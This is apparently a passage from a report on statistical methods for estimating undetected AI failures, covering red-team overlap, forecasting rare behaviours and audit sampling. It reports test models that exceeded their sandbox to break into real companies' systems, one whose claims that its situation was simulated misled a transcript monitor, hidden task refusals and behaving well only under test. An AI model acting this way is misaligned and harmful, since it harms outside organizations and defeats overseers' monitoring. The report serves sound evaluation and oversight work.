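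Another possible remedy is to wait until the number of items seen exactly once has fallen to the number seen exactly twice. Some researchers think the bias is small after that point. The image library had not reached it after 24 hours, with 95 paths seen once and 42 seen twice. In *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026) set out experiments to test this idea, including some on artificial programs in which all the code is known to be reachable.

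Red teams also use the failures they find to choose their next tests. Suppose the testers in the first example take the six failures they saw once and try each prompt again with slightly different wording. If all six failures recur, no kind of failure has been seen exactly once, and the estimated chance of finding a new kind falls to zero, even though the testers only reworded old prompts. A contest that pays only for new failures makes the estimate too high, because participants don't report repeats and every failure on the list appears once. A red team that wants a usable estimate should set aside some tests for prompts drawn at random from a fixed source, and record every repeat.

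### Comparing two lists of failures

If two red teams test the same system separately, the overlap between their lists is another clue to how many failures both have missed. This method is called capture–recapture because biologists use it to estimate the size of an animal population by marking some animals, releasing them, and seeing how many marked ones they catch the next time.

Suppose team A finds 40 failures and team B finds 50, with 10 in common. Team B found 10 of team A's 40 failures, or a quarter. If team B also found a quarter of all the failures, its 50 imply a total of 200. In general,

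estimated total = A's failures × B's failures / failures found by both

The teams have found 80 different failures between them, so about 120 remain. The estimate is sensitive to the overlap.

| Failures found by both teams | Estimated total |
|---|---|
| 5 | 400 |
| 10 | 200 |
| 20 | 100 |
| 40 | 50 |

Chance alone could easily have made the overlap 6 or 14 instead of 10, which would give an estimated total of 333 or 143. If the teams describe the same failures so differently that an analyst recognizes only five of the ten matches, the estimate doubles to 400.

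The calculation assumes that team B is no more likely to find a failure that team A found than any other failure. In practice, some failures are easier for everyone to find. Suppose the system has 50 easy failures and 150 hard ones. Team A finds 25 easy and 15 hard failures, and team B finds 40 easy and 10 hard ones, so their totals are still 40 and 50. If the teams work independently within each group, they will have about 25 × 40/50 = 20 easy failures and 15 × 10/150 = 1 hard failure in common. The estimate is then 40 × 50/21, or about 95, but the true total is 200.

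Estimating easy and hard failures separately would give the right answer, but the estimate for hard failures would depend on a single match. A second match would cut it from 150 to 75. Failures that neither team can find are missing from the estimate however the analyst groups the data. Another 800 of them would not change either list or the estimate.

The estimate is a lower bound, apart from chance and matching errors, if the failures one team is more likely to find are also the ones the other is more likely to find. This is probably true of two red teams with similar training and tools.

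Estimating the total number of failures from the overlap between two searches assumes that the searches are independent, and those of a red team and a product's users may not be. Users mostly report failures they meet in ordinary work, while red teamers look for attacks that no ordinary user would try. If a red team finds 40 failures, users report 50, and only two are the same, the formula gives a total of 1,000 (40 × 50 ÷ 2). The true total could be far lower, because the small overlap may just mean that the two groups were looking in different places. Two red teams would also produce an overestimate if they divided the work, with one testing medical advice and the other testing code. If the red team reads users' complaints and tries to reproduce them, the overlap grows and the estimate tends to be too low.

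The method counts kinds of failure, not how often users encounter them, so even a correct total would not give a failure rate. The 120 missing failures could affect one conversation in ten or one in a billion.

### Forecasting from a fixed source of queries

Testers can more easily estimate how many failures they have missed when they know how they chose their queries. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) draw test queries at random from a fixed source and forecast how a model will behave when it receives many more queries from that source. A test of 1,000 queries may produce no failures, but each query has an elicitation probability, which is the chance that it draws a harmful answer from the model. The researchers measure this by asking the same query many times or by calculating the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful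 answer. Even a query that has never produced a failure can therefore show how close the model is to failing.

They rank the queries and use the ten with the highest elicitation probabilities. Statistical theory about extreme values suggests that, for many distributions, the highest probability p among n queries will roughly follow a straight line on the right scale:

−log(−log p) ≈ a + b × log n

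The researchers estimate a and b from the ten highest values and extend the line to larger n. Suppose that among 1,000 queries the tenth-highest elicitation probability is one in a million (10⁻⁶) and the highest is one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The highest probability among only 100 queries would be roughly the tenth-highest among 1,000, so a tenfold increase in queries moved the exponent from −6 to −4, a third of the way to zero. If each further tenfold increase does the same, the exponent will be about −2.7 for 10,000 queries and −1.8 for 100,000. The worst of 100,000 queries would then produce the behavior about once in 60 tries.

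To test the method, the researchers had a model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological subjects. They made forecasts from small samples of these queries and compared them with results from much larger samples. In most of the tests, a "failure" was one specific harmful sentence or keyword. The next table compares the forecasts' errors with those of a simpler method, which fits a bell curve to the scores of all the queries in the sample.

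| What they forecast | Typical error | Typical error of the simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| highest elicitation probability | factor of 50 | factor of 250 |
| share of queries above a chosen elicitation probability | factor of 6 to 7 | factor of 2,000 to 11,000 |
| chance of at least one harmful answer | factor of 20 | factor of 300 |

Some of the forecasts behind these averages were far off. When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk for 90,000, 86 percent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72 percent of their forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were that close. About a third of those forecasts were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high.

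They also ran a smaller test that counted any answer containing a key term. In some cases, no query in the small sample had an elicitation probability above 50 percent, but one in the larger sample did. The forecasts predicted this three quarters of the time.

Even when every query looks safe, a model can be likely to give at least one harmful answer, because small chances add up across different queries as they do across repeated tries of the same query.

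These estimates assume that test queries and deployment queries come from the same source. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the two differ, and they note that attackers may change their queries in response to the model. They suggest drawing test queries from past use or a small trial release. That would work better for a product whose use is stable than for one whose users keep finding new uses for it.

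A forecast can also fail when the source stays the same. Suppose one query in 50,000 contains an unusual phrase that always makes the model fail. A sample of 1,000 queries has a 98 percent chance of containing no such query, and in that case the ten highest elicitation probabilities would not reflect the phrase's effect. The sudden jump in the fuzzing run had a similar cause, since nothing in the earlier data showed that a new region of the program was within reach.

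*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) extends this work by estimating the chance that at least one of n new queries will have an elicitation probability above some limit. It applies the formula for repeated tries to the share of test queries above that limit. The paper tests the method on 309 questions, each worded in 25 ways, using 30 percent of the resulting queries to forecast the other 70 percent. If wordings of the same question fell on both sides of that split, the test was easier than forecasting entirely new questions.

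*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) fine-tunes the model, rather than changing the forecasting method, so that forecasts of its worst behavior become more accurate. Developers still need forecasts even when they test with realistic prompts. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that OpenAI's simulation of deployment, which estimates how common behaviors are, loses resolution for very rare ones.

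### When a search finds nothing

Official certificates can depend partly on searches that found nothing. Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, describes a meeting with a company whose fuzzer helps certify the security of medical devices. The certification rules didn't specify how much fuzzing was enough, and the company said the decision to stop was based mostly on experience.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much evidence a clean result, one with no failures, provides. She compares the probability of a clean result if a model fails on a certain share of test prompts with the probability if it fails on half that share. A clean result is more probable at the lower rate, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures the strength of the evidence. A ratio of 1 means no evidence. The table shows the ratios for 520 prompts, the number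 in AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests.

| Higher failure rate | Lower failure rate | How much a clean result favors the lower rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 200 | 13.7 times |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 1.3 times |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 200,000 | 1.003 times |

A clean result on 520 prompts is therefore good evidence against a failure rate of 1 percent but almost none against a rate of one in 100,000. Testers need 458 clean answers to favor a rate of 0.5 percent over 1 percent by a factor of ten, and about 460,000 to favor one in 200,000 over one in 100,000 by the same factor. These rates apply to real use only if the test prompts are a random sample of it.

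For a red team that adapts its attacks, the number of prompts matters less than whether the team would have succeeded against an unsafe model. Suppose a team achieves its goal against 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of acceptably safe ones. If it fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. A developer who had thought the model equally likely to be safe or unsafe should now put the chance that it is unsafe at 10 percent. But if the team succeeds against 90 percent of both kinds of model, its failure provides no evidence either way. Kaur concludes that a high attack success rate doesn't make a red team's failure informative.

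Her percentages are illustrations, and a developer would have to measure the real ones. One way is to plant flaws in copies of a model and count how many the red team finds. If the team finds nine of every ten planted flaws, then finding none in the real model is fairly strong evidence that it has no flaws of that kind, but weaker evidence about flaws that nobody thought to plant.

Good–Turing can also set an upper limit on the failure rate when testers have found no failures, as it did for the image library, but they must first decide what counts as a new behavior. This is harder for a chatbot's answers than for program paths, which have a natural definition. Suppose testers sort the answers to 10,000 randomly drawn prompts into kinds, judge every answer acceptable, and find 20 kinds that occurred once. If any failure would count as a new kind, the next prompt has at most about a 0.2 percent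 chance of producing a failure. With fine enough categories, nearly every answer would be the only one of its kind, and the limit would be close to 100 percent.

Such limits can be far above the true risk because most new behaviors are harmless. In four programs with known bugs, Lee and Böhme found that the standard estimate overstated the chance of finding a new bug by a factor of roughly 120 to 3,600. Their own method overstated it by a factor of about 40 to 350.

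A search that finds no failures also provides no evidence about failures the testers can't recognize. Böhme points out that a fuzzer may trigger a security flaw without producing any sign that its checks can detect. Similarly, a red team that judges medical answers by their tone could read thousands of dangerous ones and report no failures. A search may also miss failures if the model behaves well only when it detects that it is being tested. An unsafe model would then pass as reliably as a safe one, and repeating the search would add no evidence.

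## Checking reports against full logs and random audits

A developer that keeps complete logs can search them for failures that nobody reported. Anthropic did this with its own test logs in 2026 and found failures that reports alone had missed.

### Incidents that nobody had reported

On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. Two days later Anthropic began checking whether its own models had done anything similar during tests of their hacking skills. The review, described in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), covered 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. By the next day the company had found three incidents in which Claude models gained access to real organizations' systems. The incidents involved six runs, four of which attacked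 the same organization.

The earliest of these incidents dated from April. When Anthropic published its findings, it had reached two of the three organizations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. A public software registry had automatically removed a malicious package that one of the models uploaded. Even so, neither Anthropic nor the company that built the tests knew that the test machines had internet access until the July review.

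Two victims are too few to estimate the probability that a victim reports a failure. Even if three quarters of victims normally noticed and complained, there would be about a 6 percent chance that both stayed silent. But a developer that relied on complaints would have missed both of these cases.

Google's incidents also took months to become public. In September the company confirmed that its Gemini models had broken into three companies' servers during a cybersecurity test in May (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*). The security firm Irregular ran the test and had also built the environments involved in Anthropic's incidents. Until the confirmation, Google had been one of the few AI labs with no disclosed security lapse (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). A ranking of labs by disclosed incidents would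 therefore have put Google among the safest in August.

Anthropic's July review had missed an incident too. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, Anthropic found a set of runs with internet access that its first search had overlooked. One of them, from January, contained a fourth incident. That run was not among the 141,006 in the July review, so neither reading those more closely nor checking a random sample of them would have found the incident.

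The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and a Claude model then reviewed them. This search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* notes that legal duties to report begin only when a company knows about an incident. Even though this company was actively looking, it took until August to find an incident that happened in January.

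### Which runs belong in the denominator

The four incidents took place in seven runs. Dividing by different totals gives very different rates.

| Denominator | Size | Runs with an incident | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| runs in the July review | 141,006 | 6 | 1 in 23,501 |
| transcripts in the wider search | about 481 million | 7 | 1 in 69 million |
| runs with internet access by mistake | unpublished | 7 | unknown |

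The second rate is about 2,900 times lower than the first, although the models behaved no differently. Most of the added transcripts came from settings where this kind of incident was unlikely or impossible. Some were logs of subagents, which a model launches to do parts of a task, so one run could add several transcripts to the total.

Someone who wants to know how the models behave when a test is accidentally open to the internet needs the third row. Anthropic's published figures are consistent with 70 such runs, of which one in ten led to an incident, or with 7,000, of which one in 1,000 did.

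Anthropic also simulated the situation. Claude Mythos 5, the model behind the most serious incident, took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of 150 runs. Anthropic warns that this rate is probably higher than a fixed test would produce, because a second AI system was trying to provoke bad behavior. The model also correctly treated some part of the simulated situation as fake in every run where it did severe harm.

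Unlike the test that produced the 82 percent figure, a separate experiment replayed a real transcript. Researchers restarted the model at the point where it had committed to its plan, and it went ahead with the next step about three quarters of the time. Both figures describe what the model does once it is in an unusual situation. Calculating a failure rate for ordinary use would require multiplying such a figure by the share of uses in which that situation arises, which Anthropic says it doesn't know.

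### How many incidents the last search could have missed

The search of 481 million transcripts found all four known incidents, which is encouraging but weak evidence that it catches most incidents. A search that catches only half of all incidents would find all four about 6 percent of the time. Anthropic also designed the search after learning of the four, so they were probably easier to find than an unfamiliar kind of incident would be.

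Transcript reviews are likely to miss some of the worst cases. Anthropic tested one of its monitors, which uses a Claude model to read transcripts, on three of the incidents. The monitor would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions. Mythos 5 kept writing that its environment was simulated, so the monitor treated its actions as permitted. When researchers removed this written reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of the actions. The search of the 9.2 million transcripts may have had a similar weakness, since it also relied on a Claude model.

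Reading the flagged transcripts more carefully can't show how many incidents the first scan missed. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, prove this for any filter that selects items for review. As with the worst-case bounds on complaints, every item the filter left out could be a failure.

The only remedy is to check some of the items the filter left out. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show that ruling out m or more missed failures among N₀ such items takes on the order of N₀/m checks. This is true even if reviewers choose each item based on what they have already seen and also check every item the filter selected. A simple random sample with no failures in it can rule out m or more missed failures with about as few checks as any method.

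Anthropic's first scan left about 472 million transcripts unflagged. To rule out 1,000 or more missed incidents with 95 percent confidence, reviewers would have to check a random sample of about 1.4 million of those transcripts and find no incidents. They would have to check about 122 million to rule out ten or more, and 95 percent of the transcripts to rule out even one.

For events this rare, planting examples takes less work. Anthropic could hide altered copies of known incidents among the transcripts and count how many the search finds. If it found 59 out of 59, Anthropic could be 95 percent confident that the search catches at least 95 percent of incidents like the planted ones. If it found four out of four, Anthropic could be 95 percent confident only that the search catches at least 47 percent of them. Neither result would apply to incidents that look very different from the planted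 ones.

### Sampling the unreported uses

Most failures of an AI assistant are far more common than break-ins, so random sampling is much more practical. In 1946 Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz, statisticians at the US Census Bureau, described a way to combine random sampling with incomplete survey returns. Many people did not answer mailed questionnaires, and interviewing all of them in person would have cost too much. Hansen and Hurwitz proposed keeping the mailed answers and interviewing a random sample of the people who hadn't replied. If interviewers visited one in ten of those people, each answer they collected would count ten times.

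This is called two-phase sampling, and it works for complaints too. The developer keeps all the reports, draws n of the unreported uses at random, and has reviewers check them. If x of these are failures,

estimated failure rate = (F + (N − M) × x / n) / N

The assistant in the running example had 1,000,000 conversations and 2,000 complaints, 1,000 of which were verified as failures. Suppose reviewers audit 300 of the other 998,000 conversations and find six failures, or 2 percent. That implies about 19,960 unreported failures and a total failure rate of 2.1 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.8 to 4.4 percent. From the complaints alone, the rate could have been anywhere from 0.1 to 99.9 percent.

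The random draw gives every unreported conversation the same chance of selection, so the developer doesn't need to assume anything about who complains. The developer can also use the audit to estimate the reporting ratio κ instead of assuming it, as in the earlier calculations. Users reported 1,000 of about 21,000 failures and 1,000 of about 979,000 successes, so κ is about 47. The developer could use this value to interpret next month's complaints if the assistant and its users don't change much.

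If the audit finds no failures, the estimate for the unreported conversations is zero, but their true failure rate may be higher. If a share q of them failed, the chance that n random ones contain no failures is (1 − q)^n. The largest q that still gives this result at least 5 percent of the time is

cap on q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

With 300 conversations, the upper bound is about 1 percent. Including the 1,000 verified failures brings the upper bound on the total failure rate to about 1.1 percent, with 95 percent confidence.

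| Conversations audited, with no failures | Cap for unreported conversations | Cap for all conversations | Users report at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.1% | 9% of failures |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 50% of failures |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.11% | 91% of failures |

The last column shows that complaints may miss most failures even when the cap on the failure rate is low. After 300 clean conversations, there could still be ten unreported failures for every reported one. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari similarly warn that if 1 percent of all items are relevant, and an audit shows that the relevant items a filter missed make up at most 0.5 percent of all items, the filter may still have missed half of the relevant ones.

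At ten minutes each, auditing 300 conversations takes 50 hours and auditing 30,000 takes 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of one person's work. The larger audit could put an upper limit of one in 10,000 on the failure rate among unreported conversations.

### When a certificate is valid

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari call such a cap a certificate. It is valid only if the developer finalizes both the filter and the audit rules before seeing any audit results.

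Suppose a developer audits 300 conversations at a time and stops at the first batch with no failures. If the true failure rate among unreported conversations is 1 percent, each batch has about a 5 percent chance of having no failures. Over 20 batches, the chance of at least one such batch is 63 percent. A developer who published only that batch would be applying the formula correctly, but to a misleading sample. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari allow audits that stop early, but the developer must choose the stopping rule in advance and use a calculation that accounts for it.

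If an audit finds two failures that an automated scanner missed, engineers may add a rule that catches both. They then need a fresh random sample to test whether the updated scanner still misses failures, because they wrote the new rule to catch the ones in the first audit.

Certifying caps for several groups at once also requires more evidence. Suppose the developer wants to be 95 percent confident that the caps for ten groups of users are all correct. A standard method, which Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari use for sets of filters, divides the 5 percent risk of error equally among the ten caps. A clean audit of 300 conversations from each group, or 3,000 in total, then gives a cap of about 1.8 percent for each group's unreported conversations.

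A certificate covers only the conversations from which reviewers drew the sample. If the developer replaces the model next month, it needs another audit.

### Reviewers who miss failures

These calculations assume that reviewers recognize every failure they see, which is unlikely when the logs are long. The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a review of 6,390 transcripts from the institute's safety tests, and notes that many of its transcripts are equivalent to dozens of pages. The review found that one model had refused about 30 percent of its tasks by using the tool meant for submitting answers. Anyone who saw only the scores could have mistaken those refusals for a lack of skill.

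Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, worked out sample sizes that allow for missed failures. They were looking for flaws in tests of AI agents, such as an answer left where the agent could find it. To rule out a flaw rate of 5 percent or more, perfect reviewers would need 59 transcripts without a flaw. Mohl and colleagues calculated that people who recognize 80 percent of flaws need about 75, and an automated scanner that recognizes half needs about 120. The general rule is

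transcripts needed ≈ 3 / (rate to rule out × share of failures that reviewers recognize)

When reviewers find no failures in 300 conversations, the upper bound on the assistant's total failure rate is 1.1 percent if they recognize every failure, 1.3 percent if they recognize 80 percent of failures, and 2.1 percent if they recognize half.

The share that reviewers recognize is hard to measure. Mohl and colleagues estimate that a reasonably precise figure requires about 100 confirmed flaws. If one transcript in ten has a flaw, people would have to read about 1,000 transcripts to find that many. To save time, the researchers ran the scanners first and then had people review up to 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts from each test. They weighted each reviewed transcript by the number of transcripts it represented. This is another case of two-phase sampling.

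One scanner looked for tasks that didn't make clear what form the answer should take. Among the transcripts that people reviewed, it had flagged 14 of the 20 with this flaw, or 70 percent. Weighting lowered the estimate to 25 percent, because the flaws the scanner missed were in transcripts that each represented many others. Across both scanner models and all four kinds of flaw, the weighted estimates ranged from 17 to 93 percent, so even assuming that a scanner recognizes half of all flaws was sometimes too optimistic.

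The true figures could be lower still. The reviewers could see the scanners' output while they judged these transcripts, so they may have overlooked some of the flaws that the scanners missed. They also often disagreed about what counted as a flaw, and settled ambiguous cases by discussion.

False alarms cause the opposite error and, as in red teaming, matter most when real failures are rare. A second reviewer can check every apparent failure with little work, because there are few of them. This check is even more important when a scanner flags the failures. Only about 16 percent of the flags from one of Mohl and colleagues' scanners, which looked for tools that had broken during a test, were correct.

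A scanner can still help a developer use its reviewers' time well. Suppose one flags 20,000 of the assistant's 998,000 unreported conversations, and reviewers check 500 flagged and 500 unflagged ones. They find 200 failures among the flagged conversations and one among the unflagged. The estimated totals are about 8,000 failures in flagged conversations and 1,956 in unflagged ones, for a total failure rate of 1.1 percent. Nearly all the uncertainty is in the unflagged estimate, which is based on a single failure. The 95 percent confidence interval for that estimate runs from about 50 to 10,900 failures, and checking more flagged conversations wouldn't narrow it.

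### Conversations and harms that reviewers cannot see

Privacy can prevent reviewers from reading some conversations. People tell assistants about their health and their debts, and a business customer may forbid the developer to read its employees' conversations. If a tenth of the assistant's unreported conversations are off limits, all of them could be failures. If reviewers audited 300 of the others and found no failures, the upper bound on the total failure rate would then be about 11 percent instead of 1.1 percent.

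Asking the users in the sample for permission reintroduces volunteer bias, because people with something embarrassing in their conversations may refuse. The developer can allow for this by counting every refusal as a failure, but then even a few refusals raise the cap on the total failure rate considerably. If six of 300 users refuse and the other 294 conversations contain no failures, the cap rises to 4.0 percent.

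Outsiders have more limited access to full logs. Anthropic said it would release one lightly redacted transcript and withheld the others to protect the organizations affected. It later agreed to give METR wide access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation. This arrangement lets METR check the company's count without making private records public, but everyone else has to trust METR's account.

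Even a full log may not show that anyone was harmed. In one of the incidents, the model eventually wrote that it was attacking a real company. Anthropic found that its monitor would have flagged that incident, but probably only because the model had recognized the harm and described it. Similarly, someone reviewing an assistant's conversation about medicine can check the advice against a textbook, but can't see whether the user left out a symptom, followed the advice or became ill.

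The developer could contact a random sample of users a few weeks later and ask what happened, much as Hansen and Hurwitz sent interviewers to people who hadn't replied. This could reveal harms that the users didn't connect with the assistant. Some harms appear only across many cases, such as a lender's bias against one group of applicants. To find these, an auditor would also need facts that the logs may not include, such as each applicant's group.
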